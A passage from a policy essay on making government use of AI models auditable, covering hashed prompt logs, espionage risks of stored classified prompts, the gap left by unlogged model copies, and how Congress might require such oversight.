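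The missing parts of such a check are mostly institutional. Outsiders have analyzed AI usage logs before. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes arrangements by OpenMined, a non-profit, that let researchers study trends in user logs, or let a government test a model with secret data, without giving either side full access.

### A target for spies

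The strongest security objection is that a central store of classified prompts would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it could reveal what officials knew, worried about and planned to do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises a related concern about building monitoring into AI chips. Information about military capabilities is especially sensitive, and hostile actors might be able to exploit the reporting mechanism.

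The risk that spies could steal the records is a good reason not to put them all in one archive. Each agency could keep its records on the network where officials created them, and reviewers could read them there. Agencies already log what their staff do on classified networks, so part of this risk exists now. If the key to decrypt the records were split among several people, a spy who recruited one of them still couldn't read anything. Deleting routine prompts after a few months would leave less to steal.

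Only the hashes need to leave the network, but their number could be revealing if the agency sent one for every prompt. Frankle and colleagues similarly worried that in a quiet district, the mere appearance of a judge's new order might warn a criminal gang. A single root, sent at the same time each day, does not reveal how busy the network was.

The objection is stronger against human reviewers. Every cleared reader is another person a spy might recruit, and cryptography can't remove that risk. Two dozen carefully vetted readers would add little to the number of people who can already see classified material, but they would see an unusually wide range of it.

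### The query that nobody logged

None of these designs can reveal a prompt that never entered the log. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events. Their system relies on the police and the company to report each other, so it fails if the two collude. On a classified network, the agency may fill both roles.

Attestation establishes what one machine is running, but it can't show what other machines are running. An unlogged second copy of the model would therefore defeat the arrangement, even if the attested copy kept a flawless log. An agency could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

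Reviewers could look for indirect signs of unlogged use, such as a cloud computing bill too large for the number of log entries, or database searches that no logged prompt explains. These checks would make a secret system harder to hide, but a determined agency could probably still hide a small one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial service. It rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

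The designs are therefore best at catching officials who misuse the approved system and try to cover it up afterwards. That is still very useful, because avoiding the checks would take a secret second system, which requires money, equipment and people, any of whom might reveal it.

### Who would have to require it

The executive branch could set all of this up immediately, but a later President could remove it just as easily, so a lasting version needs a law. Congress is considering legislation on government AI, including the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) and the amendments described in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly.

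O'Keefe proposes the most ambitious way to enforce such a law. Congress would prohibit the executive branch from using advanced AI in the areas most open to abuse, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The President would then have to request permission for each system and describe its users, safeguards and oversight. Congress would vote on each request as ordinary legislation, and could specify that breaking any required safeguard cancels the approval.

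Under that plan, an agency that wanted a model for domestic intelligence would have strong reason to accept outside logging, because Congress might refuse without it. Congress has had similar leverage over Section 702 through its expiry dates. O'Keefe acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems or fail to understand them. A narrower law could require only the daily hash, a fixed retention period and an alert when logging stops. It would require much less from Congress and reveal almost nothing to a spy, but no outsider would read the prompts.
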